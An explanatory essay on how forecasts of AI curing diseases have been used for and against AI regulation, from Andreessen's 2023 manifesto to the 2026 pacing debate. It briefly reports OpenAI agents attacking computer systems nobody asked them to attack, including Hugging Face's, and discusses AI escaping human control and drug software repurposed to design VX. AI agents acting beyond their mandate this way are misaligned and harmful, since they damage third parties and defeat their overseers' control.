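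*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarizes Jones's latest article. Jones accepts that AI has improved very fast and will keep doing so, but he still expects only modest effects on growth in the medium term. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor attributes it to different views of how general AI will be. If AI is good at nearly everything, it can take over the weak links too, so they no longer hold back the rest. Jones expects a long tail of tasks that resist automation because a century of data shows one, while Bayesian Investor thinks a general-purpose AI would break that pattern.

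Powerful AI as Amodei defines it would remove the many weak links that consist of work at a computer, but it can't make a tumour respond sooner. Growth forecasts are also only an indirect test of medical forecasts. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's would be a major medical achievement but might barely show in growth figures, so Jones's view of the economy and Amodei's predictions for several diseases could both be right.

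Jones (2026) also argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that society gets the large benefits of AI only after nearly all of the weak links are gone, while someone who wants to do harm may need to break just one. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If Jones is right, the dangers of a new model could arrive well before its cures.

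## How have the forecasts been used against AI regulation?

People use these forecasts to argue that regulation that delays AI also delays its benefits. The main loss would be the patients who die waiting for a cure. The argument matters most for rules that require approval before a model is released, because those are the most likely to delay it.

The promise of cures can enter a debate about AI rules in three ways. An executive may give cures as the reason to reject a particular rule. An executive may also talk about cures but oppose the rule on other grounds, in which case the objection doesn't depend on AI curing anything. Or the person citing cures against the rule may be an investor, columnist or politician instead of a company leader. Investors and columnists have made the bluntest statements. In the best-documented cases, the company leaders who forecast cures opposed rules for other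 reasons, and Altman once raised the hope of curing cancer while asking Congress for stricter rules.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, a year before Amodei's essay. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes him as writing that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together on new cures, and that AI can save lives "if we let it". Fortune (2023) quotes a harsher passage, in which he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

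He was arguing against restraint in general more than against any one rule. His list of enemies included "risk management", "trust and safety" and the "Precautionary Principle". In the medical passage, he gave no date for the cures and didn't estimate how long a rule might delay them. His examples of preventable deaths were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and a rule about chatbots would probably do little to delay safer cars.

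The accusation of murder relies on too broad a standard. By that standard, an investor who backs a dating app instead of a cancer start-up has killed the patients the start-up might have saved. The reasonable part of the argument is that governments should count the deaths a delay would cause when they weigh a rule, but they would also have to count the deaths the rule would prevent. In a second article, Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end".

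The same article asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. That was a good reply in 2023, because the best-known proposal, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and did not cover specialised medical software. The reply is weaker if general-purpose models end up doing the research, as Amodei's forecast assumes, because pausing their training would then also pause medical AI.

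Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would host him as a star guest at his AI forum the following week. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but no major law. Two weeks after the manifesto, President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It is hard to trace any of these events to the manifesto's medical passage, but the firm still stands by the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a podcast about it by Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

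### The Washington lunch of April 2024

Executives came closest to using the promise of cures to argue against regulation in April 2024, at events around a large antitrust conference in Washington. Bloomberg's *Big Tech's Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024) summarised the message from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Google as a claim that AI could help cure cancer, ease energy insecurity and reduce poverty if regulators would get out of the way. The evidence is thin even in this case, because this is the reporters' paraphrase and the article doesn't quote any of the executives linking cancer to a rule.

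The quotations it does contain are milder. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told regulators to "be careful not to fight the last war" and compared the creation of AI tools to the mRNA technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines. Haidee Schwartz, a competition lawyer at OpenAI, called the industry a "positive disruptor" and said many companies were competing in it. Both spoke at an invitation-only lunch for antitrust enforcers and corporate lawyers, hosted by the Abundance Institute, a new non-profit associated with a research centre that the businessman Charles Koch helps to fund.

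Most of the regulatory questions that industry representatives raised that week were about competition law. Enforcers worried that the biggest technology companies were tying promising AI start-ups to themselves through investments and computing deals. It isn't obvious whether stopping such a deal would delay a cure. A start-up that lost Google's money might train its next model later, but a market with more independent laboratories might produce better models sooner. Anyone who uses the hope of curing cancer to argue against antitrust enforcement would have to show which effect is larger.

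The vaccine comparison also helps Walker less than it seems to, because supporters of pre-release approval for AI models could use it too. The mRNA vaccines saved lives quickly, but only after large trials and with a regulator's permission.

Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, replied from the main conference across the street. She said that technology companies had tried to "dazzle" policymakers with the possibilities of AI, and that the laws against collusion, price fixing, monopolisation and fraud contained no exemption for AI. Her argument didn't depend on disputing the promised cures, since a company that helps cure cancer can still fix prices. Sarah Cardell, the head of Britain's competition authority, wasn't persuaded either and warned of an "interconnected web" of partnerships.

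Khan's agency continued the inquiry it had begun in January into those partnerships and published a staff report a year later. The British authority later examined several of the deals and blocked none. Nothing suggests that the talk of cancer affected either agency.

### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman promised scientific benefits at both of his best-known Senate appearances, but he took opposite positions on whether a company should need permission to release a model.

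On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the company was working on tools that could one day help with problems "like climate change and curing cancer", but that its current systems could not yet do so. Later in the same statement he said government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful, and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He also proposed a US or global agency to issue the licences, as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported.

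He said that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and offered this as evidence that the company took safety seriously. Anyone who believes that every delay to AI causes deaths would have to believe that this testing period did too.

Others at the hearing mentioned medicine while asking for rules. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, called the promise of curing cancer encouraging and said that sensible safeguards "are not in opposition to innovation". Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, spoke of drug companies using AI to find new treatments, and then of profound dangers. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, wanted independent scientists to examine models in something like a clinical trial before wide release.

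On 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race for AI" if the United States adopted a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders.

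Altman then argued that requiring approval would make the United States less competitive. He said the best AI systems need computing hardware, algorithms and data, and that American products would be worse if the United States restricted any of these more than other countries did. People would then use a better product from somewhere else, and the United States would lose the influence it gets from products like the iPhone. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed and said that pre-approval requirements would "really slow innovation in the country".

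In a later answer about Europe, Altman came closest to arguing that regulatory delay causes harm. He said that OpenAI often had to launch new features without the European Union because of the "long process before a model can go out" there, and that being months behind was "extremely painful to users". He described the harm as missing out on new products and did not say that the delay endangered patients.

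Altman did make a large scientific promise that day, but he didn't connect it to any AI rule. Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, asked the witnesses why national laboratories mattered, because she was worried about the Trump administration's cuts to research. Altman praised a partnership with public laboratories and said AI would at some point allow "a decade worth of scientific progress in a year", the same tenfold speed-up that Amodei had forecast for biology.

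His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), was more restrained. He wrote that in 2026 AI "may unlock a new wave of scientific breakthroughs" by designing experiments on problems in climate, health and national security. He gave much more space to the need for American AI to prevail over an authoritarian version. Less than four months earlier, at the White House, he had predicted that AI would cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. The hearing was an obvious place to use that prediction against approval rules if he thought it was a strong argument.

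As in 2023, several senators who mentioned medicine wanted rules. Amy Klobuchar mentioned the Mayo Clinic and solving rare diseases, then asked Altman to endorse a risk-based law, which he did. Ed Markey said that AI might find a cure for cancer but might also contribute to a climate disaster, and he wanted the government to study both. Cruz, the most hostile to regulation, based his opening statement on China, the failures of European regulation and the growth of the early internet.

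Altman said he changed his mind because he had learned more about how the world works and had become "more afraid" that policy could go too far. He still thought that some policy was good and that self-regulation was not enough. He didn't give a medical reason for the change, though one could argue that AI was far better in 2025 than in 2023 and that a rule would lead to more deaths if cures were closer. The politics had also changed, with Trump in the White House and Republicans in control of the Senate. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI*, noted that Altman faced little pushback over the reversal.

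Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval. So Altman was condemning a rule that nobody on the committee was promoting, though he had suggested something close to it himself two years earlier.

### Altman's lobbying in June 2026

In June 2026, Altman spent a week in Washington arguing against a proposal to require government approval of AI models before release. Trump had just signed an executive order that asked companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release, and Altman wanted compliance to remain voluntary. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that he urged Congress to spend more on testing at the Commerce Department and to hire experts in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, but not to give the government a veto over releases. He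 had suggested "licensing and testing" in 2023, but now supported only the testing.

The article mentions no medical argument. This is weak evidence that he didn't make one, because the meetings were private and the account of his message comes from unnamed people familiar with it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called their meeting productive and said they had discussed a "light touch" framework to prevent some harms. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed an approval requirement.

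### The fights over state laws

Most American fights over specific AI rules have been about state laws. At the 2025 hearing, Cruz celebrated the defeat of California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Cruz said the bill would have created "essentially a California DMV for AI model registration". That was misleading, because the final version required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, but not to get permission before releasing one.

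OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Scott Wiener, warning that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The company also argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous. Amodei published his essay forecasting a "compressed 21st century" in October, after the veto, so the bill's opponents could not have used that forecast.

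In March 2025, OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas about national AI policy by asking for federal preemption of state AI laws and the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It argued mainly from the Chinese Communist Party's ambition to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The administration's plan, published that July, partly met these requests by proposing to steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules.

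Supporters of the 2025 attempt to bar states from regulating AI relied on two arguments that Altman had made to the Senate in May. He said it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules, and that this was no time for the country to slow down. The House passed a ten-year ban two weeks after he spoke. In the Senate, the attempt failed after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise because she feared it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Voters could already see harms to both groups, and a promise of future cures would not have addressed her objection.

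Leading the Future, a political fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It said that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and help China. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state bill on frontier AI safety. The governor signed a weakened version of the bill in December 2025. Some of the fund's ads against Bores attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company whose customers include the federal immigration agency, and had little to do with AI policy.

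The most prominent arguments in these campaigns were about China, jobs and the burden of complying with many different laws. Somebody surely mentioned cures too, because people in the industry do so readily.

### September 2026

Opponents of regulation had their best opportunity to use the forecasts during the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Amodei had opened his essay on pacing with a forecast of cures, and Altman soon backed pacing too. Anyone arguing that a slowdown would kill patients could have quoted Amodei's first sentence against the rest of his essay.

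Trump instead cited competition with China. On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, a reporter at his golf resort in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He allowed that some guardrails might be possible and said that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot". The good could include cures, though he didn't mention them there.

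Trump was more dismissive the next day. In a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, he called the warnings a hoax and said the people issuing them might be helping China, according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026). He wrote on social media that a smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about, according to Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A 'Sick Conspiracy'* (2026).

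The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* collected remarks from Speaker Johnson, Vice President JD Vance, and several newspapers and columnists. None of the opponents of regulation it quotes mentions cures. Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but worried about losing the country's edge. He later said that industries can "self-regulate" and that rushing into regulation would mean losing "the race to China", which he called a threat to every American.

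Some of the replies are hard to reconcile with a belief that slowing AI would lead to more deaths. Vance said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected Amodei of regulatory capture, or using rules to protect established companies from newer rivals. But he also wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, that he would support a company's decision to slow down if the unreleased models were frightening enough. A voluntary slowdown would harm a patient who needs a cure just as much as one required by law. Vance and Sacks objected to the government's involvement, and neither said that a voluntary slowdown would harm patients.

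Some commentators who agreed with Trump also made their case without relying on cures. In Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), the libertarian broadcaster John Stossel argued that the country should not slow down because China would keep going and would build censorship into its systems. The benefits he described were small and immediate. Alex Epstein, an author he interviewed, said AI could take over grading from teachers and form-filling from nurses.

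Ten days later the same conservative website, Townhall, published *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026), which warned that a slowdown could harm patients through late diagnoses and missed insights. Its evidence was mostly about existing products. The FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026, and recent examples included a robot that draws blood and a program that recognises heart attacks that standard criteria miss. The FDA had cleared each of these devices before its maker could sell it, so they are odd examples against regulation. Amodei's proposal for frontier models also would not cover such specialised tools.

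The columnist partly acknowledged this by complaining that politicians group very different technologies together as AI. That is a good argument for exempting medical devices from a frontier AI rule, and a supporter of strict rules for frontier models could accept it.

The column's figures don't show that faster AI development would help, either. It cites a finding that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in a single month and that reviewers thought 43% of it preventable. Together, these numbers suggest preventable harm to roughly one patient in nine, but they don't measure how much of it AI could have stopped. The column also cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save $200–360 billion a year in healthcare costs. That estimate is based only on technology that was already available, so the savings depend on hospitals adopting it rather than on faster AI development.

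Two of its examples do involve frontier companies. OpenAI had described the use of general-purpose AI in antibiotic discovery, and Anthropic had set up biology laboratories for drug discovery within days of Amodei's essay. Under pacing, these projects could keep using existing models but would have to wait for better ones. How many patients the delay would harm depends on how much better the next models would be at biology, and the columnist gave no estimate.

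### Cures, China and jobs

The medical argument has had little visible influence on decisions about regulation. It was essential to Andreessen's manifesto and to the *Townhall* column on healthcare, but neither author had to vote on a rule or decide whether to sign one. Altman in 2025 and Trump and Johnson in 2026 could have made the same case against regulation even if nobody had predicted a cure.

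The China argument is useful to politicians because it works against almost any rule and doesn't require anyone to believe a forecast about biology. It also makes the harm from a delay sound permanent, since a country that loses a race may never catch up, while a patient can hope that a delayed cure will still come in time. An honest medical argument needs an estimate of how long the rule would delay a model and how much later patients would get treatments as a result. Nobody who made the medical argument in these cases gave one.

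Jobs were a less reliable argument against regulation, because the fear of unemployment gives some politicians a reason to regulate. Cruz pointed to more than $1 trillion of new AI projects, including data centres in Texas, and promises of investment and construction work do help opponents of regulation in places that want data centres. But at the same hearing Gary Peters, a Democrat, reminded Altman that he had once said more than 70% of jobs could be "limited by AI". In 2023 Blumenthal had called the loss of jobs perhaps his biggest nightmare.

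Promises of cures might still influence lawmakers by making them think well of AI before anyone proposes a rule, and transcripts would show little of this influence. But Blumenthal, Durbin, Klobuchar and Markey had all heard and repeated the promises, and all four wanted rules for AI anyway.

The medical and China arguments also conflict, and people who want to use both have not addressed this. If Chinese laboratories kept going while American ones slowed down, they might make some of the same medical discoveries, and patients elsewhere could eventually benefit from many of them. The more certain it is that China would continue, the fewer deaths an American slowdown would cause by delaying cures. Anyone who argues that a rule would both give China the lead and leave patients without cures has to explain why China's lead would not extend to medicine, or why its medicines would not reach the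 rest of the world.

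## How have the same forecasts been used to support other policies?

Altman and Amodei had both promised cures, but in June 2026 Altman was urging Congress not to give the government a veto over AI models, while Amodei called for one in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In the same essay, Amodei wanted drug regulators to move faster because he expected AI to produce far more drugs than they could handle. By the end of November, other people had cited the hope of cures while arguing for slower AI development, for using more computing power for medicine and less for building the next AI, and for giving everyone access to the most powerful models.

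### Stricter rules for AI, faster approval for drugs

Until then, Amodei had mainly supported disclosure laws such as California's. He thought a law written before the dangers were clear would probably require the wrong things. By June he considered the dangers clear enough, above all because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had turned out to be a serious threat to computer security.

Amodei based his proposal on aviation. Outside testers would examine every AI model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release. This is a form of pre-release approval, although Amodei would limit the power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

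In medicine, he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about regulators missing a danger. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the FDA or its European counterpart, partly because regulators assume that many candidates don't work or aren't safe. He expects AI to produce more candidates, make them safer and more effective, and reach diseases never treated successfully before. Without reform, he says, AI will "jam or overload" the system.

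He wants the agencies to decide now what would persuade them to accept an AI prediction in place of a slow experiment, so that companies can use the prediction as soon as it works. He gives six examples:

- models of how a drug moves through the body and what it does there
- predictions of toxicity, so that companies need not test a drug on several animal species
- more accurate choice of doses, so that trials need to try fewer of them
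- analysis of large datasets to check biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease, such as a protein in the blood
- synthetic control arms, so that trials need fewer volunteers
- surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and for diseases in which brain cells die

The control arm of a trial is the group of patients who get a placebo or the standard treatment. In a synthetic control arm, researchers replace some or all of those patients with the records of earlier patients, or with a model's predictions of how each volunteer would have done without the drug. A trial that needed 400 people might then need only 200, and all of them could get the new drug. In 2017 the FDA approved Brineura, a treatment for a rare and fatal childhood brain disease, after comparing 22 children who took it with 42 earlier patients who had not. Synthetic control arms can work well when the disease follows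 a predictable course and the drug has a large effect.

Comparing treated patients with earlier ones can mislead, because the earlier patients may have been sicker or had worse care. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including those nobody recorded. In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors gave thousands of women with breast cancer extremely high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, largely because women treated this way seemed to live longer than earlier patients. Randomised trials later found little or no gain in survival.

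A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. Researchers testing HIV drugs could measure the virus in the blood instead of waiting to see who died, which let regulators approve effective drugs quickly. A reliable surrogate could shorten Alzheimer's trials by years.

Relying on a bad surrogate endpoint can kill people. In the late 1980s, researchers tested two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats predict death in such patients, yet more than twice as many people died on the drugs as on a placebo. The FDA also relied on a surrogate when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021. The drug removed beta-amyloid from the brain, but its trials had not clearly shown that it slowed patients' cognitive decline. The manufacturer discontinued it in 2024.

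AI might find better surrogate measurements than people have found. But it can learn whether a measurement predicts survival only from patients whose survival is already known, so the first trials of a really new kind of treatment may still have to be long.

These proposals also set out what would have to change before one-year trials could happen. Amodei assumed such trials in his 2024 forecast but did not explain what they would require.

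### What if AI produces more drugs but not better ones?

Amodei's case for reform combines two predictions, that AI will produce more drug candidates and that a larger share of them will work. If only the first comes true, the agencies will need more reviewers, and accepting weaker evidence would be a mistake.

Suppose companies test 1,000 candidate drugs and the regulator approves every drug that passes a single trial. The trial passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. A faster trial that produces weaker evidence also passes 80% of the drugs that work, but 20% of those that don't.

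| Candidates that work | Type of trial | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Strict | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10% | Faster | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 50% | Strict | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 50% | Faster | 400 | 100 | 20% |

Regulators usually want more than one trial, so they do much better than the first row, but the pattern would be similar. If AI raises the share of working candidates to half, useless drugs would make up a smaller share of approvals with the faster trial than they do with the strict trial today. If the share of working candidates stays at a tenth, most drugs approved with the faster trial would be useless.

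Amodei acknowledges the danger, saying that nobody wants "a crop of snake-oil drugs". He prefaces his most ambitious request, for "more radical and flexible mechanisms" of accelerated approval, with "If my predictions about AI are correct". Regulators can test those predictions by watching how AI-designed drugs do in ordinary trials, and relax the rules if many more of them succeed. His more modest request, for standards that a new method would have to meet, makes sense even to someone who doubts the forecast, because if no AI method ever meets them, the agency has lost only the time it took to write them.

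The two halves of the essay are in some tension. Amodei says AI rules should resemble those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, then complains that drug regulation is too slow and too pessimistic. An opponent of AI rules could fairly ask why an AI agency wouldn't end up the same way. Limiting the agency to four dangers should help prevent that. The stakes are also different, because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a biological weapon made with AI's help could kill millions of people who had never used the AI.

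### Asking for cures and a slower pace

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, begins with a forecast of cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years. He also gives a personal reason for urgency, which is that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, but he still concludes that AI companies must slow down.

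Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

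Amodei saw little value in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he wants companies to do with the time: run their operations more carefully, work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), study how models work inside, and test them better. To gain that time, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. He then wants those governments to seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

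Altman agreed within a day, writing that pacing "will be well worth this cost", Business Standard reported. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, the cost was slower progress than OpenAI could otherwise make, because of extra monitoring and the "safety cases" it now prepares before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. In the remarks these outlets quoted, he weighed this against American competitive pressure and did not mention patients.

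According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with the others, also supported a slower pace. So the three leaders who had made the best-known forecasts of cures all wanted AI to progress more slowly than it could. Vice President Vance suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse", and the companies' motives deserve scrutiny. Still, quoting these men's forecasts as a reason not to slow down is awkward, because none of them drew that conclusion.

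AI company leaders have also accepted some delays to their own models. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons.

Pacing was already popular among the people who build the models. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI. This is weaker than asking for a slowdown, because they wanted the world to be able to slow AI but did not say when it should.

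The signatories mention benefits only in general terms. They say AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that this "is not guaranteed". They mention no diseases and don't discuss what people would lose if the benefits came later. They think a loss of control could destroy this better future, so they treat its size as a reason to be careful. In a personal comment beside the statement, Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, says he expects enormous benefits "from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos", but thinks people can have them safely only if they build the tools for pacing before they need them.

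A careful advocate of pacing would still have to estimate the harm caused by delay. If AI does cure most major diseases within ten years of its arrival, an extra year without it would be terrible for many families. The employees did not estimate that harm, and neither did Amodei and Altman in September.

### Using the benefits against a full stop

Amodei uses the benefits of AI to argue against stopping its development altogether. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The promise of cures therefore supports a compromise in his thinking, which is to slow AI development because of the danger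 without permanently giving up the benefits.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. The question is useful because a worldwide pause would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian rivals, leaving only the benefits and his confidence in safe development to justify continuing.

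Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. Their blog post said that AI was already "helping us find treatments for diseases" and that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Their position implies that they would give up any cures that require superintelligence if they could find no safe way to build it.

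### Thayer's plan to aim AI at cancer

In November 2026, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, demanded in Townhall that AI companies deliver the cures they had promised. He noted that Amodei had published *Machines of Loving Grace* two years earlier and said Americans were entitled to ask which diseases AI had cured since. He wanted the companies to "stop racing toward recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, "and start curing disease".

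Under the plan, each frontier company would commit at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. The outside evaluators that the companies had recently agreed to admit would check compliance. Trump would also direct the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for scientific research, to cure cancer before his term ends in January 2029.

Thayer cites an estimate that frontier companies now use less than 40% of their computing power to run models for use in the world, which leaves more than 60% for everything else. His plan would limit that remainder to 25%, so unless the companies' total computing power grew, the amount available for research and training would fall by more than half. This would greatly slow AI development, although Thayer presents the plan as an alternative to a government mandate.

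The 75% rule would do little for cancer by itself, because a company could meet it by running chatbots and coding assistants. Only the Genesis Mission part is aimed at disease. Thayer says several companies have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the programme, and he calls curing cancer by the deadline "very doable". He thinks computation may now be the main bottleneck in biomedical discovery, but his evidence for AI's abilities comes from mathematics, where proofs don't have to be tested on patients. Cancer is many diseases, and even imatinib took nearly three years to get through trials and approval, while Thayer's deadline was only a little over two years away.

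Whether Thayer's plan would delay cures depends on whether they require better models or only more use of existing ones. If today's models could already find cures with enough computing power, society could slow the development of new models with little loss to medicine, and the plan would provide much of the benefit with less of the danger. If only much better models can find cures, as Amodei's 2024 forecast assumes, the plan would delay them.

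Thayer's idea of redirecting computing power came from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. According to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, Zuckerberg says Meta has committed most of its computing power to serving people, but he rejects a coordinated slowdown. He thinks companies have enough reason to be careful because customers don't want agents that disobey them and courts can hold companies liable for harm.

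In August, Zuckerberg used the hope of cures in *The Future is for Everyone* to argue for another policy, giving everyone access to superintelligence. He expected AI to help people discover drugs "to cure a family member's disease". Wide access would let more people look for cures, but an AI that could help an amateur design a drug for a sick relative would be very good at biology, and some of the people using it would want to do harm.

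### The shared-premise argument

The difficulty with Zuckerberg's example applies to any forecast of rapid cures. The abilities that would make AI so useful in medicine would also make it dangerous, so someone who relies on those abilities to oppose safeguards has to deal with the danger too. In steps:

1. According to the forecast, AI will soon be able to do a century's worth of biology in about a decade.
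2. To do that, it would need expert knowledge of biology and programming, the ability to work alone for days or weeks, and the ability to order materials and direct experiments.
3. People could use most of the same abilities to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and an AI that escaped human control could use them for its own ends.
4. So if the forecast is right, AI will soon be able to do great harm unless something prevents it.
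5. Someone who opposes a safeguard because it would delay those cures has accepted the forecast, and therefore has to explain why the harm is unlikely, why the safeguard wouldn't reduce it, or why the cures are worth the risk.

Amodei repeats the definition of powerful AI from his forecasts of cures word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay about risk, and says that this is the level of AI that worries him. He had also written in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay that made those forecasts, that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be.

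The argument also applies to people who warn that AI will soon be able to design a pandemic, who can't consistently dismiss its medical promise as hype. A drug executive with modest expectations, who thinks AI will cut development from 12 years to eight, can doubt the dangers without contradiction. But if that forecast is right, delaying AI would also cause far fewer deaths than the boldest forecasts imply.

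One reply to the second step is that medicine may not need an AI that can do everything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures but can't hack into a bank. Companies could build other specialised tools to predict toxicity or design trials, and society could have many of the cures without a general-purpose system that is hard to control. This is plausible for some of the work, though nobody has shown that such tools could produce a century of progress in a decade. The reply also weakens the medical case against regulating frontier AI, because if specialised tools will provide the cures, a rule that covers only general-purpose models will delay few of them.

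Specialised tools can be dangerous too. In 2022, researchers at a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, reported that a small change had made their drug-design software select for toxicity instead of against it. In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the new molecules, and making them would have been much harder than designing them.

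Another way to separate the uses is to build a general model that helps with cancer but refuses to help with weapons, or to give only approved laboratories access to its most dangerous knowledge of biology. These safeguards could work quite well, but someone has to check that they hold when people try to get around them. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would do this.

Others reply that defences will improve as well. Amodei argues in his second pacing essay that the same AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious AI. In June he suggested that faster drug approval could help defend against biological attacks. A vaccine is of little use until regulators approve it. In computer security, an AI that finds a flaw can help the software's owner fix it before anyone exploits it.

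Defence looks harder in biology, and Amodei himself wrote in a footnote to the June essay that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in that field. A defender has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to millions of people, and those are among the slow steps that would hold up a cure. An attacker needs no clinical trial but still faces some of the delays that slow all biology, such as failed experiments and materials that are hard to get. The argument is therefore less certain for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, in which an AI can do nearly everything through a computer.

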